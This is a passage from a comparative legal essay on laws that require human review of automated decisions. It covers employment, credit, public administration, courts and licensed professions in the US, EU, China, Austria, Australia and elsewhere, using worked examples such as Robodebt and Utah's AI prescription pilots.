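No general federal law restricts automated decisions about people. Most American employees also work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. State rules on automated decisions are therefore often the only rules that require a person to consider the case. California will soon have two overlapping sets of such rules.

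The first comes from the state's privacy agency under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses covered by that act, mostly companies with annual revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 residents, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in matters such as employment, lending, housing, education and health care. A business stays outside them if a qualifying reviewer takes the decision. This reviewer must:

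1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
2. analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business without such a reviewer must tell people about the technology before using it on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

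The second is the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), by an American law firm, explains that it covers all public and private employers in the state but protects only employees, so that independent contractors fall outside it. It applies only to discipline and dismissal and has two tiers:

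- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision.
- If it relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the output turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the reviewer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it to support the decision.

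For the first half of 2027, only the privacy rules will apply to a dismissal in California. During those months, a large warehouse company could let its software dismiss a worker if it had notified her beforehand and let her appeal to a qualified person. From July, the software may only score and flag her. If the company relies mainly on the score, a manager must corroborate it, and the company must give her a separate written notice in plain language when it tells her she is losing her job. The notice must state that the company primarily used an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. It must also name someone she can contact and explain her rights, including her right to a description of her own data that the system used.

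The faulty scanner shows how much depends on the reviewer's choice of evidence. If he compares the score with the scan logs, the numbers will match, because both contain the same error. He would find the fault by talking to the worker or her supervisor. The act forbids rubber-stamping but allows either method. Corroboration also cannot correct the choice of whom to investigate. Another worker may be just as slow but never be investigated, because the software did not flag him.

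The phrase "primarily relies" will cause the most argument, since neither the act nor any guidance defines it. Employers have an incentive to deny that they primarily relied on an automated system, because they can then avoid the notice and corroboration requirements. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once a worker shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied anyway. Crowell & Moring advise employers to keep records that show where human judgment was decisive. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which a large company could treat as a cost of business, but workers can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

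In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. President Trump singled out the act in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the general duty of care. A company must now give notice when it uses automated technology in important decisions, such as those on employment or credit. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the technology's role, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The warehouse's software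 could therefore still dismiss the worker in Colorado. The federal challenge mainly targeted duties that are not in the new law, though a future lawsuit could target the new ones.

American legislators can write rules for a single type of decision, and these are sometimes more useful than a general principle. The duty to corroborate specifies what a manager must do with a flag, which Article 22 does not. But the protection has large gaps. A warehouse worker in a state without such a law has none of these rights, and the No Robo Bosses Act does not give them to a contractor doing the same job in California. The law also changes quickly, as it did in Colorado, so companies may hesitate to build procedures around it.

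### China: a right to an explanation and a right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to companies that use personal data for automated decisions. They must make the decision-making transparent and its results fair. They may not use it to give people unreasonably different prices or terms, a provision aimed at online platforms that charged loyal customers more. If an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, she can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The company must also carry out an impact assessment before it uses automated decision-making.

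A dismissal almost certainly has a "major influence" on the worker's rights, although the law does not define that term. The warehouse may let the software score and flag her, and even propose or issue the dismissal, but if she refuses the automated decision, a person has to decide. She can also ask how the software arrived at the result, and sue if the company rejects her request.

Here, too, labour law limits the employer more firmly than data law. A Chinese employer that wants to dismiss someone for poor performance must first train her or move her to another post, and may dismiss her only if she still cannot do the work. It must also give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, and tell the trade union its reasons beforehand. A low score for three weeks would not satisfy these conditions, whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

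The right to an explanation is the best feature of the Chinese model, because it does not depend on the word "solely". An employer that made the decision through automated means cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. The right to refuse is less well designed. The article sets no deadline, no standard for the person who then decides, and no rule on whether the dismissal is suspended in the meantime. A manager who simply repeats the software's conclusion may have complied. As in the UK, the worker has to know about the right and be willing to use it against her employer.

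### The dismissal under each law

The table shows how data-protection and AI rules apply to the flagged worker. Employment law may require more in each place, as it does in Germany, the UK and China.

| Law | What the software may do | What a person must do | Notice to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Log, score, flag and draft the letter | Decide before the dismissal takes effect, with real power to reject the flag | What data the employer collects and why; for a solely automated decision, also its logic and consequences |
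| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Dismiss, if the score uses no sensitive data | Intervene if she asks | Information about the decision and ways to contest it |
| California, January to June 2027 | Dismiss, with an opt-out or a human appeal | Hear the appeal | Notice before use; explanation on request |
| California, from July 2027 | Log, score and flag | Decide, and corroborate the score if the employer primarily relies on it | Written notice with the decision, if the employer primarily relied on the score |
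| Colorado, from January 2027 | Dismiss | Review the decision on request, as far as commercially reasonable | Notice of use; explanation after the dismissal |
| China, Article 24 | Dismiss, unless she refuses the automated decision | Decide if she refuses | Transparency about the process; explanation on request |

To use one procedure in all these places, a company could have a manager examine each flag before the company acts on it, ask the worker for her side, check at least one source other than the scan logs, and write down the reasons. The company would still need different notices for different places. Dismissals are rare enough for this to be practical, but hiring and lending involve far more decisions.

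### Hiring and credit

A popular employer may receive thousands of applications for one post. Recruitment software typically ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top fifty. Under the test used by the British regulator, the ICO, each person's case needs a review, so the software alone has rejected everyone else. The ICO lists recruitment without meaningful human involvement among its examples of decisions with a significant effect. The employer can proceed in the UK if it gives rejected applicants the safeguards, but in the EU it needs an exception. Joint guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities accept that sifting may be necessary for a contract when applications run to tens of thousands, but it is unclear whether this covers an ordinary employer with a few hundred. The Commission's amendment would resolve such cases in the employer's favour.

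California's No Robo Bosses Act does not cover hiring. The state's privacy rules do, but an employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it uses automated decision-making technology only to assess their ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. California therefore gives less protection to an applicant rejected by software than to an employee flagged by it. This is defensible because an employee loses an income she already has. But applicants are less likely to find out why they failed, and a faulty ranking system used by many employers can repeatedly shut the same person out of work.

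Under the SCHUFA ruling, a bank in the EU that refuses every applicant below a certain score needs an exception under Article 22, and so does the agency that supplied the score. A revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also covers lenders whose staff make the final decision. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review. As in the Chinese approach, these rights do not depend on proving that no human took part.

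In the UK, a bank may refuse credit automatically and deal with challenges afterwards. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose algorithm sets credit limits in real time, while staff look at a case only if the customer objects. This review is a safeguard, but it comes too late to make the original decision a human one. In the US, an older federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and it does not require a human reviewer. California's privacy rules add little here, because they exempt most of the data that banks collect under federal financial-privacy law.

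## Decisions by public authorities and courts

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to public authorities in the EU as it does to companies, but authorities can more easily use its exception for decisions authorised by law, because a legislature can pass the statute they need. The limits on automating their decisions therefore lie mostly in national administrative law. Many countries limit the automation of decisions that involve discretion, the freedom a law gives an official to choose between several lawful outcomes.

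A city might grant a parking permit to anyone who lives in a zone and has a car registered there, with the option of making exceptions in cases of hardship. A resident's application has one right answer, and software can find it by checking two registers. A woman who lives across town and drives in every night to look after her father can only ask for an exception. Someone has to weigh her situation against the shortage of spaces, and two conscientious officials could lawfully disagree.

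### Germany: a legal basis and no discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appraisal, according to Lexmea's online edition of the act. The legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling date the section's introduction to 1 January 2017.

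An authority has discretion when, once a rule's conditions are met, it "may" do something, such as grant the carer her permit. It has a margin of appraisal when the law lets it judge whether the conditions themselves are met, and courts check that judgement only for certain errors. Authorities have such a margin only in a few areas, such as exam marks and the appraisal of civil servants.

Most vague legal terms carry no such margin. Deciding whether a trader is "unreliable" takes judgement, but German courts review the answer in full and treat only one answer as correct. The wording of section 35a therefore doesn't stop software from deciding the question. The section distinguishes questions with one legally correct answer from questions with several, however easy or hard they are.

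The need for a specific legal provision probably keeps more hard cases away from software than the ban on discretion does. A typical provision, on broadcasting fees, is Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets the regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically and repeats the two exclusions. Tax and social security law have their own rules. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that those authorities may automate a decision as long as nothing in the case calls for an official. For example, an official has to look at a tax return if the taxpayer fills in the text box for explaining something unusual.

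Other authorities must also take account of important facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg, one of the states that copied section 35a, added this duty alongside that section. The city's software could refuse a permit because the register shows no car, but not if the applicant has written that she bought one last week and enclosed the papers.

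Germany has so far changed the act without moving this limit. The Bundesregierung's progress report, *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), describes a 2026 law that lets an email replace a signed document from July 2027, and a further bill on permits that count as granted when an authority doesn't answer in time. The government may go further, since its modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts, according to the digital industry association Bitkom.

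### Austria: automation by regulation, with an easy way out

Austrian law has required a person to approve every administrative decision. According to the government's notes on its reform bill (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*), a fully automated system could not satisfy this rule because each case needed an act of will by the authority. On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to change the rule. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new section 18a covers decisions made by fixed rules and by AI. The upper house's approval was considered a formality, and the change takes effect once the law is published.

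Ministers choose by regulation which matters an authority may automate. APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a government press release, lists the other conditions:

- the authority must be able to intervene at any time
- each system must go through a documented test phase and be technically traceable
- the authority must keep checking that the decisions are lawful
- automatic decisions must carry a label

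The person affected has two weeks to object and need not give a reason. The objection cancels the decision retroactively, and the authority has to decide again. This seems a good arrangement for a sewer charge, the government's example, since the resident loses only a little time by objecting.

The dispute is about what else ministers might automate. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, told the committee that only mass decisions were suitable, and a ministry official assured members that AI would not weigh evidence. But according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, which cites the news site heise, the law also covers cases involving discretion or margins of appraisal. If so, a later minister could go beyond these assurances without asking parliament.

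The digital-rights group epicenter.works had asked for the exclusions to be in the statute. In *AVG*, its comment on the draft, it named asylum and social assistance as areas to exclude, and predicted that every new regulation would otherwise lead to a dispute about fundamental rights and cause the delays the reform was meant to end. In its open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, the group accepts full automation for low-risk mass procedures that follow clear rules, but objects that the bill hardly distinguishes the programs used for these procedures from language models.

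### Five other places to draw the line

Sweden gives authorities the most freedom. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 allows one official, several officials together, or an automated process to make a decision, and it does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Municipalities have had a similar power since July 2022. Each authority has to judge for itself whether a type of case is suitable for automation.

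Finland followed in May 2023 with much tighter rules. An authority may automate a case only if the case needs no individual assessment, or if an official has already made that assessment. The system must apply rules that people wrote in advance, which keeps machine learning out of the decision itself. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision must be able to request a correction free of charge, and a person must handle the request. The authority must also publish its decision to start automating.

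France's limit comes from its constitution. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, accepted a law that allows administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, provided that the authority masters the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. A literal reading of this rule might allow a language model that its developer has frozen, since the model does not revise its rules, but the authority would still struggle to explain how it handled a case.

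Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, sorts systems by their impact on people, from level I for brief and reversible effects to level IV for permanent ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A scored questionnaire on the system's design, data and impact sets the level. One question is whether the system replaces human decisions that require judgement or discretion. Discretion therefore counts in the assessment but, unlike in Germany, does not by itself rule out automation. The immigration department sets its own limit by letting software find that routine visitor-visa applicants qualify but leaving refusals to officers.

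In Australia, many individual statutes allow a department head to use computer programs and treat a program's decision as the department head's own. Without such a clause, a program's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. The Federal Court held by a majority that the tax office had not made a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. The Austrian government's notes also treat a decision as an act of will. From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies whether they use programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people.

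The table applies each country's rules to the parking permits, as if a national authority issued them.

| Country | A resident's permit | The carer's hardship exception |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, with a legal provision | No |
| Austria | Yes, if a regulation covers it | Apparently possible, but against the government's assurances |
| Sweden | Yes | Possible, if the authority finds it suitable |
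| Finland | Yes, by rules that people wrote | Only after an official has assessed the hardship |
| France | Yes | Not by a system that revises its own rules |
| Canada | Yes | Yes, if the assessment puts the system at level I or II |
| Australia | Yes, if a statute provides for it | Depends on the statute |

### Robodebt

The best-known failure of automated administration, Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved no discretion. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual income, so the software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

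Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats her as someone who hid income and owes money.

Officials had previously used such mismatches only as a starting point, and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't answer or couldn't find the payslips, the system used the average. The volume rose from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

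The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people on this basis, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It later repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, concluded in July 2023 that removing people from the process at the outset was a key factor in the harm. An official who had compared the debt with the file would often have seen that the person had worked for only part of the year. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions that would provide a clear way to seek review, explain decisions in plain language, and let independent experts examine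 the rules in the software.

The missing human check was only part of the failure. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not lawful without new legislation. An official who applied the same formula would also have produced the same false debts, and when staff were again involved in many cases later on, they still relied on averages. The clause that treats a computer's decision as the department head's could not make these decisions lawful.

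A ban on automating discretion would not have prevented Robodebt's errors. How much someone earned in a given fortnight is a question of fact, and the software got it wrong because nobody had collected the evidence. The German duty to consider facts that the automatic procedure would miss addresses this problem more directly. But it helps only people who respond, and Robodebt did the most damage to those who did not.

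### Language models in government offices

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning commission, list 13 uses of language models in the civil service, including answering questions from the public, checking application documents, drafting texts, and recommending to law enforcement officers how to handle a case. Departments must keep the models in a "supportive" role, label their output, warn users about their limits, and keep and audit logs. Counties should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own.

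Under the guidelines, manual review is one of several measures that a department may choose, along with real-time filters and cross-checks between models, so a person does not have to check every output. The guidelines also do not expressly forbid letting a model decide a case. The extent to which the model only supports the officer's decision depends on whether the officer ever departs from its recommendations.

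In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports experiments in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He also cites the scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who for this reason find the legal distinction between fully automated and human decisions too simple. Section 35a has the same gap as Article 22. If an official confirms a model's recommendation to refuse the carer, the ban on automating discretion does not apply, however little thought the official gave the decision.

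### Courts

Judges have discretion in much of what they do, and nearly every rule on AI in court reserves the judgment for them. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology develops. AI output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and judges may stop using AI at any time.

The EU AI Act classes systems that help judges to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, as high-risk. According to Recital 61, AI may support judges but not replace them, and humans must make the final decisions. Recitals help to interpret an act but impose no duties, so the Act restricts these systems without banning them. France goes further in one respect by barring its courts from basing a judgment about a person's conduct on automated processing that evaluates that person's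 personality.

The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted one of the strictest court policies on AI in July 2025. Judges and staff of the state's district courts may not use AI to reach findings, grant relief or write orders and judgments. They may use approved AI tools for other tasks, but they must record each use, and a translator or judge must check any translations. Breaches can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

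Courts have nonetheless automated some orders for decades. A German creditor can apply for a payment order, which the court's computers may process without anyone checking whether the debt exists. The order includes a notice that no one has checked this. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the case can go to a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can have the order enforced. This works fairly well because most such debts are undisputed and objecting takes little more than a form.

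### Does the reason for the line still hold?

When Germany wrote section 35a, programs could check registers but could not weigh a hardship plea. Language models can now read the carer's letter, compare it with earlier cases and draft a reasoned decision. The argument that machines are not competent to make such decisions is therefore much weaker than it was in 2017. Caputo cites research in which algorithms made better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. In a 2025 experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago, the model GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The model was swayed by precedent but not by a sympathetic defendant, while the judges were swayed by the defendant but not by precedent.

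If sympathy for a defendant is a bias, the model did better. But legislators often grant discretion so that decision-makers can consider personal circumstances that the rules ignore, and someone who sticks closely to precedent may be bad at that. A single model also repeats its mistakes in every similar case, whereas officials' mistakes vary. These are reasons to test a system on each type of decision, as Austria requires, but not to exclude every discretionary decision in advance.

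The argument from legitimacy has held up better. A legislature that gives an office discretion hands it a small part of its own power, on the understanding that a minister or mayor answers for how the office uses it. A model that decides ten thousand hardship cases sets the city's hardship policy, although nobody elected or appointed it. The city could consult the public and then write the policy down, for instance that caring for a relative at least four nights a week counts as hardship. American agencies consult the public on new rules, and Caputo proposes something similar for decisions handed to AI. Accountable people would then have made the policy, but a written rule covers the cases its drafters foresaw, and officials have discretion largely to handle the others.

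The objection is stronger for courts, because a judge must be independent of the government, which may be a party to the case. Whoever trains, updates or instructs a model that writes judgments could influence all of those judgments at once, without pressuring any individual judge.

To challenge a decision effectively, a person needs to know the reasons for it. Caputo notes that American courts require agencies to give their true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. A language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what produced its answer. People do this too, and Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting AI systems might one day reveal more about a system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until then, a court reviewing a model's decision can check only whether the stated reasons are good. German law lets authorities dispense with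 a hearing and written reasons for some automated decisions, which is sensible for fee notices but would be indefensible for hardship cases.

Austria lets people cancel an automated decision without giving a reason, so they don't need to understand it first. But as with the British right to challenge, this only protects people who act. Australia's Robodebt scheme collected money from 381,000 people, many of whom paid debts they did not owe, before the government admitted that its method was unlawful.

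Whether a decision involves discretion is therefore a poor guide to whether a person should make it. Averaging income involved no discretion and did great harm, while section 35a forbids letting software grant the carer's permit, although that would do little harm to anyone. A better rule would let software grant requests under criteria that an accountable office has adopted, and require an official for refusals, debts and penalties that rest on disputed or missing facts. Canada's visa software already works roughly like this. The rule has a drawback where permits are scarce, because every exception that software grants takes a space from a neighbour, who receives no decision to challenge.

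## Medical and legal work reserved to licensed people

Physicians, therapists and lawyers need a state licence to practise, and this requirement limits what software can take over even where no law mentions AI. Statutes typically define the practice of a profession and forbid anyone without a licence to engage in it. Licensed people may use tools and assistants but are responsible for the result, and the licensing board can punish them for signing off on unlicensed work. Since a program cannot hold a licence, an act within the definition is lawful only if a licensed person performs it or takes responsibility for it.

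When a patient's blood pressure tablets run out, software may remind her, ask about side effects and check her other medicines, but a pharmacist needs an order from a licensed prescriber before dispensing more. Her doctor may sign an order that software has prepared. The general standard of care determines how closely the doctor must check the order before signing, and a court or licensing board usually applies that standard only after something has gone wrong.

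Many lawmakers have found this too vague for AI. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, counts about 40 states with legislation on how far health-care providers may use AI in treating patients. Some of these laws restrict claims about who or what is licensed. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has forbidden companies to suggest falsely that an AI system holds a health-care licence or that a licensed person is giving its advice (DLA Piper, 2025).

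### Therapy in Illinois: a barred function

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may keep notes, handle bills and appointments, and draft treatment plans that the therapist must review and approve. Clients must consent in writing if AI works from recorded or transcribed sessions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

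A therapist in Chicago could therefore have a program remind a client of an appointment. But it would be illegal for the program to also ask how he had slept and suggest a breathing exercise, even if she read every transcript the next morning. The ban on using AI to detect emotions is harder to defend, since she could check what the program detected as easily as a draft treatment plan.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. It defines therapy as any service to improve someone's mental health, so it is unclear whether it covers general chatbots, which it does not mention. Many people who cannot find a therapist will use these chatbots anyway, with no professional involved. Utah addressed the same need differently, through an agreement with the company ElizaChat for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers,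 according to the National Law Review.

### Insurers' refusals: one decision kept with a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves much less. American health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Under the act, software may not deny, delay or change care wholly or partly on this ground. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The act does not stop software from approving treatment.

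Later laws in other states differ in a few important words. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and exercise independent judgement. Nebraska only prohibits using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal, so an insurer there could comply by adding a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the AI, as an employer can under Article 22.

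A licensed reviewer may still not read the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An inspector can at least compare the time spent with California's list of what the reviewer must consider.

State insurance laws also do not reach health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. A House bill would set a national rule. According to Skeete, in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed professional would have to decide every refusal that involves medical judgement and could not presume that the AI's output is valid. The notice to the patient would have to state the AI's role and the reviewer's credentials. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs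 on Healthcare AI Oversight* lists the House bill among proposals still before Congress in November 2026.

### Prescriptions in Utah: a function opened by permission

Around April 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Utah gets around this by promising not to enforce some of its own rules. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement was signed in October 2025 for twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more. The service started in January 2026.

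A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national prescription database and can then authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It covers about 190 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances, and it passes doubtful cases to a physician.

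Utah's agreement suspends state enforcement against the company for unlicensed conduct, and against any clinician who serves only as the named prescriber. Normally, a clinician can lose their licence over a prescription issued in their name. Prescriptions in the pilot still carry a clinician's name, but the agreement removes that risk, although injured patients can still sue. The state cannot waive federal law, which also requires a licensed prescriber. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so the pilot depends on both the state and the FDA choosing not to act.

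#### What the first results show

In August the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician has to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who found almost a third of those referrals overly cautious.

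By these figures, in about 6 of every 100 requests, the AI working alone would have renewed a prescription that the first physician was not yet ready to approve. A second physician usually was ready, which raises the agreement rate to 97 per cent if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so they could easily miss an illness the patient had not mentioned.

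Utah has started an independent review. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state in April to suspend it. The board argues that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Whether the AI makes patients safer depends on whether it replaces a clinical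 reassessment, a renewal without contact, or no refill at all. The state has since tightened the pilot's requirements on access to patients' health records, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board.

#### First prescriptions without a doctor

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. One lets August AI refill medicines for stable adults, and another lets Expect Fitness draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The third goes further than Doctronic's pilot by letting Nolla Health's app score a patient's acne from photographs of the face and issue a first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review for Nolla's pilot, and Healthesystems describes those in Doctronic's contract.

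| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may authorise | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First prescriptions and renewals of eight acne creams and gels |
| Physician reviews each case before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| After that | Random sample | At least 10 per cent each month |

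Fierce Healthcare describes a looser second phase for Doctronic, with checks on only 10 per cent of cases. To advance, Nolla must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no case that should have gone straight to a physician. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement figure would fail the first test and its 97 per cent figure would pass, so a regulator that uses such a threshold has to specify how to count agreement.

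A federal bill, H.R. 238, would treat an AI system as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*). The bill has been in a House committee since January 2025 (PolicySoup, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*). Even if it passed, Utah's pilots might not qualify, because they rely on agreements with an agency and no statute names the drugs.

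### One X-ray reader under several laws

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It leaves any image it cannot confidently classify as normal to a person. Certification covers whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose, but separate radiation protection laws determine who must evaluate the image.

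The EU's radiation-protection directive places each medical exposure under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, meaning a doctor, dentist or other entitled health professional. This responsibility includes evaluating the outcome, and member states decide how the practitioner must exercise it. A hospital might argue that a radiologist who approved an AI program and audits its reports has taken responsibility for all of them. A stricter authority could answer that the directive requires a practitioner to take responsibility for each individual exposure.

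Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, require employers to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. That person must be adequately trained and formally entitled by the employer, but need not be a radiologist. In many British hospitals, trained radiographers report X-rays. The regulations are written for human staff, so a British hospital that let ChestLink issue the only report would apparently break them. It could still use the program to sort images or draft reports.

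In the United States, federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, but they have no such requirement for photographs of the retina. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image.

Some of the evidence on ChestLink comes from a test that Louis Plesner and colleagues published in 2023, using past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Senior radiologists had classified 429 of the images as normal and 1,100 as abnormal. The program cleared 120 of the normal images, so it could have taken over about 8 per cent of the reporting. It also wrongly cleared 10 abnormal images, one of them with a critical finding. The program recognised 99 per cent of the abnormal images, while the hospitals' original reports, written by radiologists, had recognised 72 per cent.

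A radiologist who rechecked everything the program cleared might therefore add little safety, and the argument for a human evaluator in these cases is mostly about responsibility. Letting the program clear X-rays alone saves little in hospitals where most patients are ill, but it would probably save more in general practice, where more X-rays are normal.

### Lawyers: California's SB 574

American lawyers already have duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision, which Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* points out apply to AI without any new statute. California has added one. Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and since it sets no date of its own it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text, whose central sentence is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."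 Lawyers who use such AI to assist them must also:

- keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access
- take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors
- disclose the use of AI to the court in every document they submit
- personally verify every citation in a court filing

The last duty exists because AI tools have repeatedly invented quotations and cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) mentions a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, and a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-invented content. The committee also argues that AI is unfit to practise law unsupervised, but this argument is weaker because it relies on GPT-4, a 2023 model that current systems have far surpassed.

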